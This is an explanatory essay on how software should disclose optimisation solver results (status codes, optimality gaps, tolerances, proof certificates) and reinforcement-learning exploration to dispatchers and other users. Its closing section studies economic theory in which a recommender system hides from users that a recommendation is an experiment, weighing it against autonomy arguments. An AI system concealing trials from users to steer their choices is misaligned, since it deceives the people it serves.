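| Stopped at the time limit with a load | TIME_LIMIT | FEASIBLE | "The program ran out of time. This is the best load it found, and no allowed load is worth more than 56." |
| Stopped at the time limit without a load | TIME_LIMIT | UNKNOWN | "The program found no load in time. One may exist." |
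| Proved that no solution exists | INFEASIBLE | INFEASIBLE | "No load meets all the rules entered." |

The last two rows call for different responses. If the firm has promised both A and B for today, the van can't carry them in one load, because the parcels weigh 11 kg together. The dispatcher has to phone a customer or find a second van. After an UNKNOWN result, running the program for longer may be enough. If the screen shows "no plan available" in both cases, the dispatcher can't tell from it which response is needed.

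Gurobi returns the status TIME_LIMIT whether or not it has found a load, so the software has to check for one separately. CP-SAT's FEASIBLE status doesn't record why the run stopped. A template that prints "ran out of time" has to get that reason from the log.

Software that searches a status for the word "optimal" will also make mistakes. Gurobi has a LOCALLY_OPTIMAL status, currently a preview feature, for solutions that pass a mathematical test of their immediate surroundings. A much better solution may exist elsewhere, just as parcel A beats every load one small change away but still loses to B and C. The SUBOPTIMAL status can mislead in the other direction. It means Gurobi couldn't meet its optimality tolerances, which doesn't by itself show that a better solution exists.

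Even a result reported as OPTIMAL can fall slightly short of the best possible, because solvers stop once the gap is small enough. The default threshold in Xpress is 0.0001, or 0.01%, and FICO states that when a run stops this way, its solution will be "declared optimal". If values are whole numbers, a small van's load worth 2,380 is still the best, because the default leaves room for an improvement of only about 0.24 and the next possible value is 1 higher. On a national delivery plan worth 5 million, the same threshold leaves room for an improvement of 500.

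The larger danger is a tolerance raised to save time. If an engineer set it to 40% in Xpress, the program could start with parcel A, calculate a gap of 36%, stop and report A as optimal. Gurobi with the same setting would continue, because it calculates the gap as 56%. CP-SAT also reports OPTIMAL when it stops at a gap limit, according to Google's documentation for version 9.11, which advises checking the bound to see the actual gap.

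Infor's scheduling software stops by default when it finds a schedule within 2% of the bound, and Infor's manual advises customers to consult the company before changing that setting. A schedule that costs 50,000 a week could therefore cost about 1,000 more than the cheapest possible one. The disclosure should describe it as "within 2% of the lowest possible cost" rather than "optimal", which means basing the wording on the bound and tolerance in the log as well as the status.

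Solvers also allow tiny violations of the constraints, because they calculate with rounded numbers. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* gives a default tolerance of one millionth of the constraint's unit, so a van's load could exceed a limit in kilos by a milligram, which is harmless. But in some badly scaled problems, rounding errors grow as large as the tolerance, and the solver can no longer determine whether its solution satisfies the constraints.

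*Feasibility and optimality*, from the documentation of the open-source solver HiGHS, adds that solvers apply tolerances in different ways, which can produce "a misleading claim of optimality". For problems that involve whole-number choices, like the van example, the company Gurobi writes that it is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal."

"Proven" usually means that a well-tested program completed its proof in slightly inexact arithmetic. This seems good enough to act on for most loading plans, since a mistyped weight is much more likely than a rounding error to cause a bad load. A firm that needs more assurance can ask for a certificate.

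### When a heuristic has no bound

Some heuristics come with neither a guarantee nor a usable bound, but the firm can still measure how well they perform, ideally on past cases with known optima. It could run an exact solver to completion on the parcels from each of 200 past mornings, then run the heuristic on the same parcels. The dispatcher could then read, for example: "This method doesn't prove that its load is the best. In tests on 200 past mornings, it found the best load on 130. Across all 200, its loads were worth 2% less than the best on average, and 11% less at worst."

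This evidence covers only mornings with known optima. An exact solver finishes most easily on small or simple problems, and the heuristic may also do well on those. If none of the 200 mornings had more than 60 parcels, the average gives little support to a recommendation for a morning with 150. The firm can report results by problem size, and can leave the average out when today's problem is unlike any it tested.

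Showing the worst case on the screen also matters. An average shortfall of 2% could come from losing 2% every day or from losing 20% one day in ten, and a dispatcher who can cope with a steady 2% loss may not be able to cope with a 20% loss in one day.

For heuristics that make random choices, the firm should also report how much the result varies between runs. In the three-parcel example, local search can start from five allowed loads, counting the empty van. From B, from C, or from B and C together, it ends at the best value, 49. From A or from the empty van, it ends at 36, because adding A is the best first step and no small change then improves the load. A single run from a random start therefore misses the best load two times in five. If the program makes five runs with independent random starts and keeps the best result, it misses about 1% of the time (0.4 to the power of 5).

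Agreement between runs can be misleading, though. A program that always starts from the value-per-kilo rule will return 36 every time, but only because its runs share a starting point. "Twenty runs gave the same load" is evidence that the program is consistent, but it is evidence of quality only if the runs started from different places and the method has a good record on cases with known answers.

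A comparison with current practice shows whether the recommendation beats what the depot would do without it. If the dispatcher would have sent A, "13 more than your usual load" is a good reason to switch to B and C, even if nobody knows whether 49 is the most the van could earn. The comparison is fair only if both loads obey the same rules and are valued the same way. It also shouldn't replace a claim about how close the load is to the best possible, because a large improvement on a poor routine can still earn much less than the van could.

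If the firm has none of this evidence, it can still confirm in the disclosure that the load is within the weight limit, and say that nobody has measured how close the method comes to the best load. Software may misreport this, because missing values often become zeros. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) presents a software library for analysing solver results that deals with a similar problem. Depending on the solver, asking for the value of relaxing a constraint can produce an error, a blank or a misleading 0. The library reports a quantity only when it can justify it, and marks the rest as unavailable. A disclosure template needs the same rule, because showing "gap: 0%" when there is no bound would falsely claim that the load had been proved optimal.

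### Certificates

Until now the dispatcher has had to trust the solver's result without an independent check. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) cites numerous reports of solvers returning invalid solutions or wrongly reporting a solution as optimal. The paper recommends certifying algorithms, which produce a proof along with the answer. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks the proof without relying on the solver.

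Checking that B and C fit takes one sum, but checking that they are the best load requires accounting for every other load. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains that for a real solver, this means checking many of the groups it created while branching.

For the van, a complete certificate fits in a few lines. Let a, b and c be 1 if the parcel travels and 0 if it stays behind:

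```
Weight limit:   6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10
To prove:       36a + 25b + 24c ≤ 49

If a = 0:
  b ≤ 1 and c ≤ 1, so the value is at most 25 + 24 = 49

If a = 1:
  5b + 5c ≤ 4
  b + c ≤ 0.8            (divide by 5)
  b + c ≤ 0              (b and c are whole numbers)
  so b = c = 0, and the value is 36
```

The argument uses only a few kinds of step: combining inequalities, rounding down where the quantities are whole numbers, and splitting into cases. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a certificate format, now known as VIPR, built from these steps. A checker reads the statements in order and confirms that each follows from earlier ones. The rules are simple enough that researchers can write their own checker without being experts on solvers.

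The certificate doesn't depend on how anyone found B and C. The load could have come from a heuristic, a dispatcher's guess or a language model's suggestion. Once a sound checker accepts the proof, the load is the best for the problem as written. Certificates therefore help when a language model can't reliably describe its own method, because nobody needs that description to confirm that the load is the best. Similarly, if Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, accepts a proof, the proof's correctness doesn't depend on any account of how a person or an AI found it.

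Certificates are most common in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, where a solver tries to make a set of logical conditions true together. The main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required proof logs for several years. The practice carries over to optimisation because "49 is the best" means that no allowed load is worth 50 or more, which is a claim that certain conditions can't all hold. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) lists constraint programming and automated planning among the fields now adopting proof logs, and says the checkers are much simpler than the solvers.

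Independent checking is less developed in commercial planning. Virtually all solvers for problems like the van's use rounded arithmetic, and Hojny and colleagues point out that such solvers can't produce certificates that others can verify independently. SCIP 10, released in November 2025, has an exact mode that avoids rounding and can write a VIPR certificate. CP-SAT has options to save proofs of its logical deductions, but according to Google's *Interface SatParametersOrBuilder*, checking one kind of proof can take longer than solving the problem did. A depot that needs its plan by 6:40 could send the van first and check the certificate later, as an audit of the solver. The morning's disclosure should then leave out any claim that the certificate has been checked.

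A certificate also covers only the mathematical problem that the checker received. When an AI agent rewrites an optimisation problem, for instance to make it easier to solve, *RPX* (2026) provides certificates that relate the new version to the original. In the van example, adding "A must travel alone" would be safe because A can't share the van anyway, but deleting C from the list would be unsafe because it removes the best load. *RPX* can't confirm that the original problem matches what a person asked for in ordinary language, so that needs separate checking. For example, if a language model left out the toolbox, a valid certificate would still confirm the wrong load.

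The checker could also contain a mistake. Some research groups have proved mathematically that their checker is correct, but the program that accepts *RPX* certificates doesn't yet have such a proof. Even so, a short program that many people can inspect is easier to trust than a large solver.

### Whether "optimal" misleads

Some people would avoid the word "optimal" because a solution is optimal only for the stated problem, and users may take the word to mean "the right decision". *Parameters*, a chapter of an online guide to CP-SAT, similarly warns that bounds "may give a false sense of quality" because the model and the data are usually imperfect. Even an engineer who knows this can forget it when a screen shows a gap of 0%.

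The objection is right about the word on its own, but removing the claim wouldn't solve the problem. A heuristic also works on the stated problem, so a load labelled "good" can be just as wrong about the toolbox. The dispatcher would also lose the useful fact that nobody needs to spend the morning looking for a better combination of the same parcels. That time is better spent checking the weights and the limit. The harm a wrong limit does to the user is a separate matter from how the program searched.

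The phrase "optimal load" doesn't show a dispatcher which assumptions to check, so it is better to state the objective and the constraints: "Of all the loads up to 10 kg that you can make from parcels A, B and C, none is worth more than B and C, at 49." A dispatcher who knows about the toolbox can then object to "10 kg", and one who has just accepted a fourth parcel can see that it is missing.

A real plan may have hundreds of constraints, and nobody would read a sentence that listed them all. The disclosure can start with the objective and the constraints that limit the answer. Together, B and C weigh exactly 10 kg, so the weight limit is one of those constraints. Fellahi's library can identify such constraints and report them by the names the user gave them.

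That selection would miss some errors, however. If somebody had entered a limit of 10.5 kg, B and C would still be the best load, with half a kilo to spare, so the limit wouldn't appear to matter. But if the real limit were 9 kg, the load would be illegal. Safety and legal limits should therefore always be visible, along with anything important that the program is known to ignore, such as delivery times.

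"None is worth more" is also better than "the best" because several loads can tie. If a fourth parcel, D, also weighed 5 kg and were worth 24, B with D would earn as much as B with C. A dispatcher who reads "the best load is B and C" might leave D behind even though D's customer is in more of a hurry. "None is worth more" allows for another load of equal value, and the program could also list the ties it finds.

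A hurried reader of "best found" may notice "best" and miss "found", so it's safer to begin by saying that the search didn't finish: "The program ran out of time before it could rule out a better load. The one below is worth 49, and no allowed load is worth more than 54."

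## Reporting results of reinforcement learning

Unlike a solver, which can prove a limit on how good any load could be because it works from entered values, a learning system has only estimates. Its disclosure therefore has to report how much evidence supports the recommended option and how much exploration influenced the choice.

### Three meanings of the label

The sentence "this recommendation came from reinforcement learning" fits three quite different situations.

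Some systems stop learning before they are put to use. For example, a firm trains a policy on a million simulated delivery days, tests it, freezes it and installs it at the depot, where it returns the action with the highest estimated value each morning. The dispatcher sees the action the system estimates to be best, rather than one it is trying out to learn from, but can't see whether the training still matches current conditions. If a bridge has closed since the training ended, the estimates may be poor, and a frozen policy won't correct them. It therefore helps to tell the dispatcher when the training ended, what data it used, and how well the policy has performed since.

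In other cases, the system is still learning, and today's option may be a trial.

The label "reinforcement learning" also fits most language models, because developers usually train them partly by this method, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. When such a model suggests a load, it normally isn't trying the load out to see what happens, and its training doesn't show that the load is good. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that how good an explanation seems and how much it improves people's decisions are separate targets, and that training on preferences aims at the first. It is more useful for the dispatcher to know whether a planning program ran.

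Some providers continue to train their models on user interactions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes turning live user interactions into reward signals and producing a new version of its coding model every five hours. But training on people's reactions differs from choosing an answer to see how they react. The statement "We use your responses to train later versions" would disclose the training, but not that a particular answer was a trial.

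Random behaviour doesn't show whether a system is using reinforcement learning either. A language model may answer the same question differently each time because its software samples words at random, without anyone recording which answer works best. Some learning systems also explore without randomness.

### One record, three rules

Suppose a system recommends one of two routes for a daily delivery to a hospital and counts a trip as a success if the van arrives on time. The van has arrived on time on 140 of 200 trips by route A (70%) and 6 of 10 trips by route B (60%).

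Route B has a worse record than route A, but also a much shorter one. If every success rate was equally plausible before the first trip, there is now a 95% chance that A's true rate lies between about 63% and 76%. For B, the range is about 31% to 83%, so B could easily be the better route. A system that always recommended the route with the better average would probably never collect enough data on B to tell, because it would keep sending the van by A.

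The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy, the rule from the earlier parcel example, which chooses the option with the best average on 90% of days and picks at random on the other 10%. Half of the random picks are B, so B's selection probability is 0.05.

UCB1, a rule from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), involves no chance. It adds a bonus to each route's average, and the bonus is larger for a route with fewer trials. In the formula, ln is the natural logarithm:

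```
score = average + √(2 × ln(all trials) / trials of this route)

Route A:   0.70 + √(2 × ln 210 / 200)  =  0.70 + 0.23  =  0.93
Route B:   0.60 + √(2 × ln 210 / 10)   =  0.60 + 1.03  =  1.63
```

The system recommends B because it has the higher score, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. The 1.63 can't be a success rate, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, and it should not appear on the dispatcher's screen. If B continued to succeed on 60% of trips, UCB1 would recommend it about 90 times in a row before A's score exceeded B's. For a daily delivery, that means three months of trials and about nine extra late arrivals.

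Thompson sampling draws a random success rate for each route, and rates that are likelier given the route's record come up more often. It then recommends the route with the higher draw. One morning the draws might be 0.71 for A and 0.64 for B, so the van takes A. The next morning they might be 0.68 and 0.75, so it takes B. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the method recommends B about 22% of the time.

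*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the chance of the rule picking an option equals the probability, given the record so far, that the option is the best one. That 22% is therefore also the probability that the option is best, not the chance that the van will arrive on time.

| Rule | Chance of recommending B today | What leads to B |
|---|---|---|
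| Epsilon-greedy, 10% exploration | 5% | A random pick |
| UCB1 | 100% | A large bonus for few trials |
| Thompson sampling | About 22% | A higher random draw for B |

Under epsilon-greedy, the software can log whether it made a random pick. Thompson sampling has no separate random pick to log, because it follows the same steps every day, and both B's six successes and its short record make it more likely to be recommended. If B had reached 60% over 200 trips instead of 10, the rule would recommend it only about 2% of the time, so most of the 22% comes from uncertainty. Still, no single choice of B is purely exploration or purely exploitation. The same is true of UCB1, because its score for B includes both an average and a bonus.

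For these two rules, the software can record whether the recommended option had the highest estimate, rather than use a yes-or-no field for "exploring", which doesn't suit them. If the option didn't have the highest estimate, as with B, something other than the estimate decided the choice.

The rules also differ in how much information their trials are likely to yield. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Epsilon-greedy gives the second and third equal shares of its random picks, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first, so further trials of it would be close to useless. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A user who reads "we are trying this option to learn about it" therefore can't assume that the trial will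 yield much information.

Auer and colleagues also proved a limit on UCB1's expected loss compared with always choosing the best option. If the true rates are 70% and 60%, the hospital's expected loss with UCB1 is at most about 1,106 on-time arrivals in a million trips. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed 10% would lose about 5,000 even if its estimates always ranked the routes correctly, because it keeps sending 5% of trips by B. Auer and colleagues address this by reducing the exploration rate over time.

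For the first 210 trips, UCB1's guarantee limits the loss to about 428 arrivals, which is more than the number of trips. The guarantee can help a firm choose a rule for the long run, but unlike a solver's optimality gap, it doesn't limit how far today's recommendation falls short.

### What to put in the disclosure

For the hospital route, the record behind a recommendation of B could contain:

| Field | Entry |
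|---|---|
| Estimated value | On time on 60% of trips |
| Number of observations | 10 trips |
| Selection probability | 5%, 100% or about 22%, depending on the rule |
| Best-known alternative | Route A, on time on 70% of 200 trips |
| Who gains from what the system learns | Later deliveries to this hospital |

The estimate should appear with the number of observations behind it, because 60% of 10 trips justifies much less confidence than 60% of 1,000. The count should include only trips like today's. If all 200 trips by route A took place in summer, they are weak evidence about an icy morning.

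The report also needs to state the time span that the estimate covers. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the total reward from a whole sequence of actions, so they may recommend a detour to refuel today because it avoids a longer one tomorrow. A dispatcher who sees only today's delay could mistake the detour for an experiment, although the system estimates that it is the best choice over the two days.

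Selection probability is mainly useful to engineers and auditors. If epsilon-greedy sends 5% of trips by B, an engineer can count each of them as 20 trips when estimating how B would perform if every van took it. This doesn't work with UCB1, because on any given day one route has no chance of being chosen. A dispatcher who saw "selection probability 100%" would probably take it as certainty about B, when UCB1 picked B because so little is known about it.

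Including the best known alternative shows users how much worse the trial is likely to turn out. Here the gap is 10 percentage points, or one extra late arrival in every ten trips. Without this figure, users might think "on time on 60% of trips" is the best anyone can do.

The last field matters because exploration may give some users worse recommendations while others benefit. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) measured these two effects separately on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. They divided users into four groups by whether they saw exploratory videos (about 6% of what they were shown) and whether their recommender had trained on data from such videos. Users who saw exploratory videos but whose recommender had not trained on the data engaged 0.53% less than users with neither. Users who saw none but whose recommender had trained on the data engaged 0.28% more than that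 same group.

The exploring users also benefited, forming 0.55% more strong connections with video creators, which the researchers defined as repeated engagement with the same creator. When users had both the exploratory videos and the better-trained recommender, the increase was 3.5%, with no significant change in how much they watched.

A hospital that receives a van every day risks a late delivery today but benefits from a better choice of route later. A customer who orders once takes the same risk, but only other customers benefit. Explaining the choice of route only as a way "to improve our service" would hide that difference.

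If the firm discloses exploration, one sentence can cover everything the dispatcher needs: "Route B is partly a trial to help plan later deliveries to this hospital, and it has been on time on 6 of 10 trips, compared with 140 of 200 for route A."

"Partly" is accurate for UCB1 and Thompson sampling, because B's record contributed to the choice. If epsilon-greedy picked B at random, the sentence should begin "Route B is a random trial". When the system recommends A, "Route A has the best record so far" is true under all three rules.

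### Splitting a recommendation into exploration and exploitation

With two routes, anyone can see that B's bonus outweighed its lower average. The bonus's effect is harder to see when a recommendation combines several adjustable settings, because some may be there because they have worked well and others because nobody has tested them much.

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test takes a lot of time or money. Bayesian optimisation isn't usually called reinforcement learning, but it involves the same trade-off between using existing information and gathering more. The paper's example is an exosuit, a garment that supports the wearer's back. Its two settings control how much it helps with lifting and with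 lowering, and the best combination varies from person to person.

After each test, the method updates a statistical model that predicts how good each untested combination will be and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then proposes the combination with the best score. Rodemann and colleagues use a score called the confidence bound, which, like UCB1's, combines the prediction with a weighted allowance for uncertainty. Unlike a solver's bound, it isn't a proven limit.

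The method divides the score between the settings using Shapley values, a game-theory technique for sharing out a joint result. It starts with an average combination of settings and changes one setting at a time to its proposed value. Because the effect of a change can depend on which settings have already changed, the method averages the effect over every possible order.

Here is an invented case with two settings, in which a higher score is better:

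| Settings at their proposed values | Predicted comfort | Uncertainty bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Lifting only | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Lowering only | 52 | 22 | 74 |
| Both | 62 | 26 | 88 |

Changing the lifting setting first adds 8 to the predicted comfort, and changing it second adds 10, so its share is the average, 9. Its share of the bonus is the average of 2 and 4, or 3. The same calculation for the lowering setting gives 3 for comfort and 13 for the bonus. The four shares add up to 28, the rise in the score from 60 to 88.

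This works because Shapley values are additive, so a setting's share of the whole score equals its share of the prediction plus its share of the bonus. The wearer could learn that the lifting setting is there mainly because the model predicts it will be comfortable (9 of 12 points), while the lowering setting is there mainly for exploration (13 of 16).

These shares depend on the weight an engineer gives to uncertainty, though, and a higher weight makes the same combination look more exploratory. They also depend on the baseline, because they measure differences from an average combination. In one of Rodemann and colleagues' tests, on a mathematical function with a known best answer, the proposals late in the search were less uncertain than average, so uncertainty counted slightly against them. A small or negative exploration share therefore doesn't prove that the method ignored uncertainty.

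### The simulated team

To test whether the split is useful, Rodemann and colleagues simulated people working with the optimiser. They used real data from 15 healthy volunteers, who had lifted a 2 kg load with the exosuit and said which of two combinations they preferred. From these answers, the researchers estimated how much each volunteer would like any combination, and treated the estimates as the volunteers' true preferences.

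A second optimiser simulated the person in each team. It began with 90 data points, to represent a person's knowledge of their own preferences, while the machine began with three. In the Shapley team, the simulated person compared the ratio between the lifting and lowering shares of the predicted value with the ratio in their own past choices. If the two ratios differed by more than a factor of two, the person replaced the machine's proposal with their own.

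The researchers compared this team with the machine alone, the person alone, a team in which the person stepped in every second round, and a team that compared the proposed settings instead of their Shapley shares. They ran 40 simulations of ten rounds each. The Shapley team had the best average result for all 15 volunteers, and its lead was statistically significant for ten.

That is encouraging, but the simulated person had a large advantage in knowledge. When the researchers drastically reduced this advantage, all the teams did worse than the machine alone. A wearer with only a vague idea of what suits them might therefore do better to accept the proposals.

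The simulated person also used only the exploitation shares. The split removed exploration from the comparison, but nobody in the simulation had to read "this setting is mainly a trial" and decide how to respond. None of the five arrangements used undivided Shapley values, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the split.

A simulated person also applies the same rule perfectly every round, whereas a real wearer might misread the chart, get tired, or reject every later proposal after one uncomfortable trial. The reviewed version of *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2025) still relies on simulation and leaves a user study to future work. CISPA, the German research centre where Rodemann works, also describes user studies as the next step.

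### Tests with people

Other researchers have tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation on people, though not this split. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, had 213 participants adjust a simulated egg cooker with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. An optimiser suggested starting values, and participants had five attempts to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. They succeeded with 29% of eggs without explanations and 54% with them. Trust scores were also slightly higher with explanations. The format of the explanation (a chart, a list of rules or a sentence) made no significant difference to success.

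The explanations listed which settings to change and gave a range for each. For the ostrich egg, one setting could go from 0.4 to 1, the explanation recommended 0.6 to 0.7, and the correct value was 0.7. Participants may have done better because the explanation narrowed down the answer, without understanding how the optimiser worked. Everyone also did the eggs without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

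Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence that people relied too heavily on the explanations. But every explanation was truthful, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would reject a bad one. The explanations also didn't distinguish values that the optimiser predicted would work from values it selected as tests.

*Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) reports a smaller test, in which five AI researchers repeatedly chose between two options from an optimiser. Their average score was 1.83 with explanations and 1.69 without. Here too, participants did the task without explanations first, and results from five specialists are a poor guide to how a dispatcher would respond.

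Recent studies of explainable reinforcement learning mostly measure something other than reliance. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 40 people compared explanations from two systems for tasks such as issuing heat alerts and preferred those from the new system. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such ratings aren't enough and that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people do. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* supports this with an earlier experiment in which the design that helped people most received the worst ratings.

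*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised study of 70 people that measured whether explanations helped them identify why an agent in a computer game had failed. The researchers also predicted that explanations would increase trust, which is desirable only if the agent deserves more of it.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. This is a reasonable test of understanding for a frozen policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, but it works less well for a system that explores at random. With Thompson sampling, a dispatcher who understood the hospital system perfectly would predict route A every morning and be wrong about 22% of the time.

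## Whether to tell users that a recommendation is an experiment

A firm whose system explores has to decide whether to tell users which recommendations are trials. A user who knows may refuse, and then the system learns nothing. Getting self-interested people to try uncertain options is a problem economists call incentivised exploration, and much of their work concludes that the system should withhold some of its information.

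### The argument for keeping quiet

Suppose a navigation app advises a different driver each morning. The usual road has a 50% chance of getting a driver there on time, so it is worth 0.5. A new road has just opened, with a 40% chance of always being clear (worth 1) and a 60% chance of always being jammed (worth 0). It is worth 0.4 on average, so a driver with no other information takes the usual road.

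There is also a 50% chance that the app already has data on whether the new road is clear, say because the firm has sent out a test car. If so, the app recommends the new road only when it is clear. Otherwise, it recommends the new road anyway to collect that data.

| What the app knows | Chance | Recommendation | Average value of the new road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new road is clear | 0.2 | New road | 1 |
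| The new road is jammed | 0.3 | Usual road | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | New road, as a trial | 0.4 |

A driver who sees only that the new road is recommended can expect (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.7, or about 0.57. That is better than the 0.5 expected from the usual road, so the driver should accept. A driver who is also told "this is a trial" expects only 0.4 and takes the usual road. The app then gets no data on the new road, and the next driver faces the same choice.

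The trial would have left that driver 0.1 worse off on average. After the trial, each driver can expect 0.7, because the app can send them by the new road if it is clear and by the usual road if it isn't. That is 0.2 more than before, so one later driver is enough to make the trial worthwhile for drivers as a group, although the driver who takes the risk gets none of the benefit.

The conclusion that the app should keep quiet depends on several premises, which Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, a survey of the theory, sets out:

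- The system can advise users but can't force them or pay them.
- Each user chooses once and cares only about their own result.
- Somebody has to choose an option before anyone can learn how good it is.
- The untested option looks worse than the familiar one.
- The system sees everyone's results, while each user sees only the system's message.
- Users know the rule behind the messages and correctly work out what a recommendation implies.

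The system also has a benign aim, to maximise the total benefit to users. If all of this holds, telling users that a recommendation is a trial removes their only reason to follow it. *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets*, a 2022 paper on online marketplaces, accepts that users offered an unknown option will "never knowingly follow the recommendation". Its solution is to make those recommendations look the same as recommendations of options the system has identified as good.

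The argument goes back to Kremer, Mansour and Perry's *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (2014). In their example, two options each pay a fixed but unknown amount, one between −1 and 5 and the other between −5 and 5, with every amount in each range equally likely. The first user picks the first option because it pays 2 on average and the other pays 0. If the second user can see the result, they try the other option only when the first paid less than 0, which happens one time in six.

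Now suppose the planner hides the result and recommends the other option whenever the first paid 1 or less. In those cases the first option paid 0 on average, the same as the other option's average, so the second user has no reason to refuse. The first option pays 1 or less one time in three, so hiding the result doubles the chance of a trial. Later users will accept a trial even when the first option paid more than 1, because by then a recommendation may mean that an earlier trial succeeded.

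Kremer and colleagues also prove that only a limited number of users have to explore, however many there are, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. They give a real example, the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route.

### What a firm can say under this theory

The theory assumes users know the rule, so they can know that the system explores. In the navigation example, five out of every seven recommendations of the new road are trials (0.5 / 0.7). The app could print that figure, and the driver would still expect 0.57 and accept. The app only has to withhold whether today's recommendation is a trial. Telling users "We sometimes recommend new roads to find out how good they are" is therefore compatible with the argument. Telling them "the new road is faster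 today" isn't, because on most mornings when the app recommends the new road, it has no information about whether that's true.

This works only if the app has the answer at least a third of the time. Otherwise its recommendation is worth less than 0.5, and even an uninformed driver should refuse it. The app also needs a source of information other than the drivers. Kremer and colleagues note that a planner can't persuade anyone to explore if the familiar option is certain to be better than the other option's average. That is true of these two roads, so without the test car no driver would agree to go first. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) shows that when users have different preferences, there may be options that no system can get some users to try.

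The premise about users' reasoning looks the weakest. A driver has to trust that the proportion of trials is five in seven rather than six in seven, and then do the calculation in the table. In *For the ‘Greater Good’*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed a policy that reveals only part of the information and showed that, in theory, it should still work when people depart from perfect rationality in several well-documented ways. In an online experiment with 2,600 people, it did no better than full information. One experiment doesn't refute the theory, but a firm can't assume that withholding information will help.

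### Showing past results instead

Another approach is to show each user a selection of earlier users' choices and results instead of a recommendation. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018, revised March 2026), Immorlica, Mao and colleagues show how a system can encourage exploration this way without telling anyone anything false.

Suppose the usual road gets drivers to their destination on time on 60% of trips and a new road does so on 65%, but nobody knows either figure. Drivers judge each road by the average of the results they see, assume an untried road is on time 50% of the time, and take the usual road when the two tie. If every driver sees every earlier result, they all take the usual road as long as its average is at least 50%. That average has a one in three chance of never dropping below 50%, in which case nobody ever tries the better road.

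The app could instead split the first 40 drivers into 20 pairs. The first driver in each pair sees no results and takes the usual road. The second sees only what happened to the first. In 40% of pairs the first driver is late, so the usual road has an average of zero and the second driver tries the new one. That gives eight trips on the new road on average, and the chance that no pair tries it is about 1 in 27,000. Everyone from the 41st driver onwards sees all 40 results. (Telling 60% from 65% reliably would take many more pairs, but the principle is the same.)

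Two conditions keep the selection of results from misleading drivers. The app decides whose results each driver will see before anyone sets off, so it can't pick out the bad trips on the usual road. And a driver who sees someone's result also sees every result that person saw, so the driver doesn't need to wonder why that person chose that road. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that drivers can take the data at face value. This is much easier than working out what a bare recommendation implies.

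The pairs are the simplest version. Over a million users, they result in roughly 10,000 fewer on-time arrivals than always recommending the better road, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. A more elaborate version with many overlapping groups cuts that loss to about 1,000, which matches the best any learning rule can guarantee. It also lets every user see a fair share of the earlier results.

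The March 2026 revision puts more emphasis on transparency and argues that each user sees the full history of the process that affects them. This is correct in a mathematical sense, but the second driver in an unlucky pair gives up the usual road because of one late arrival. Everything on the screen is true, yet the app may hold dozens of other results that would have changed the driver's mind. A fairer screen would add, "We hold other drivers' results and are not showing them yet. We chose which results to show you before we knew what they were." Adding this has no downside in the model, because drivers already know how the app selects the data, but real drivers might ask for the other results.

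Immorlica and colleagues also assume that the stakes of any one choice are small, which they justify with examples such as films and restaurants.

### The case for telling

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, look at AI systems that automatically run experiments on their users. They apply three principles, each of which gives a reason to label a recommendation as an experiment when it is one: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk) and justice (distributing the risk fairly).

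The most direct argument for telling users is autonomy. In the navigation example, the firm gains from keeping quiet exactly when the driver would refuse if told, and in those cases its silence overrides the driver's own choice.

Someone who defends not telling users could reply that drivers might accept the rule in advance. Kremer and colleagues point out that users who don't know their place in the queue have no conflict with the planner, since each is as likely as anyone else to benefit from other people's trials. This is a good argument for the rule, but it amounts to consent only if the firm publishes the rule and lets people decline. It is also less convincing for a driver who knows that the road opened this morning, because that driver can tell they are early in the queue.

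Labeling a recommendation as an experiment can also reduce the risk, because the user often has information about the day's circumstances that the system lacks. A route planner may have a record of 210 deliveries to a hospital, but only the dispatcher knows that today's van is carrying blood for an operation and tomorrow's is carrying clean linen. If the planner labels its route as an experiment, the dispatcher can refuse it today and accept it tomorrow, so the trial still happens but a late arrival does less harm.

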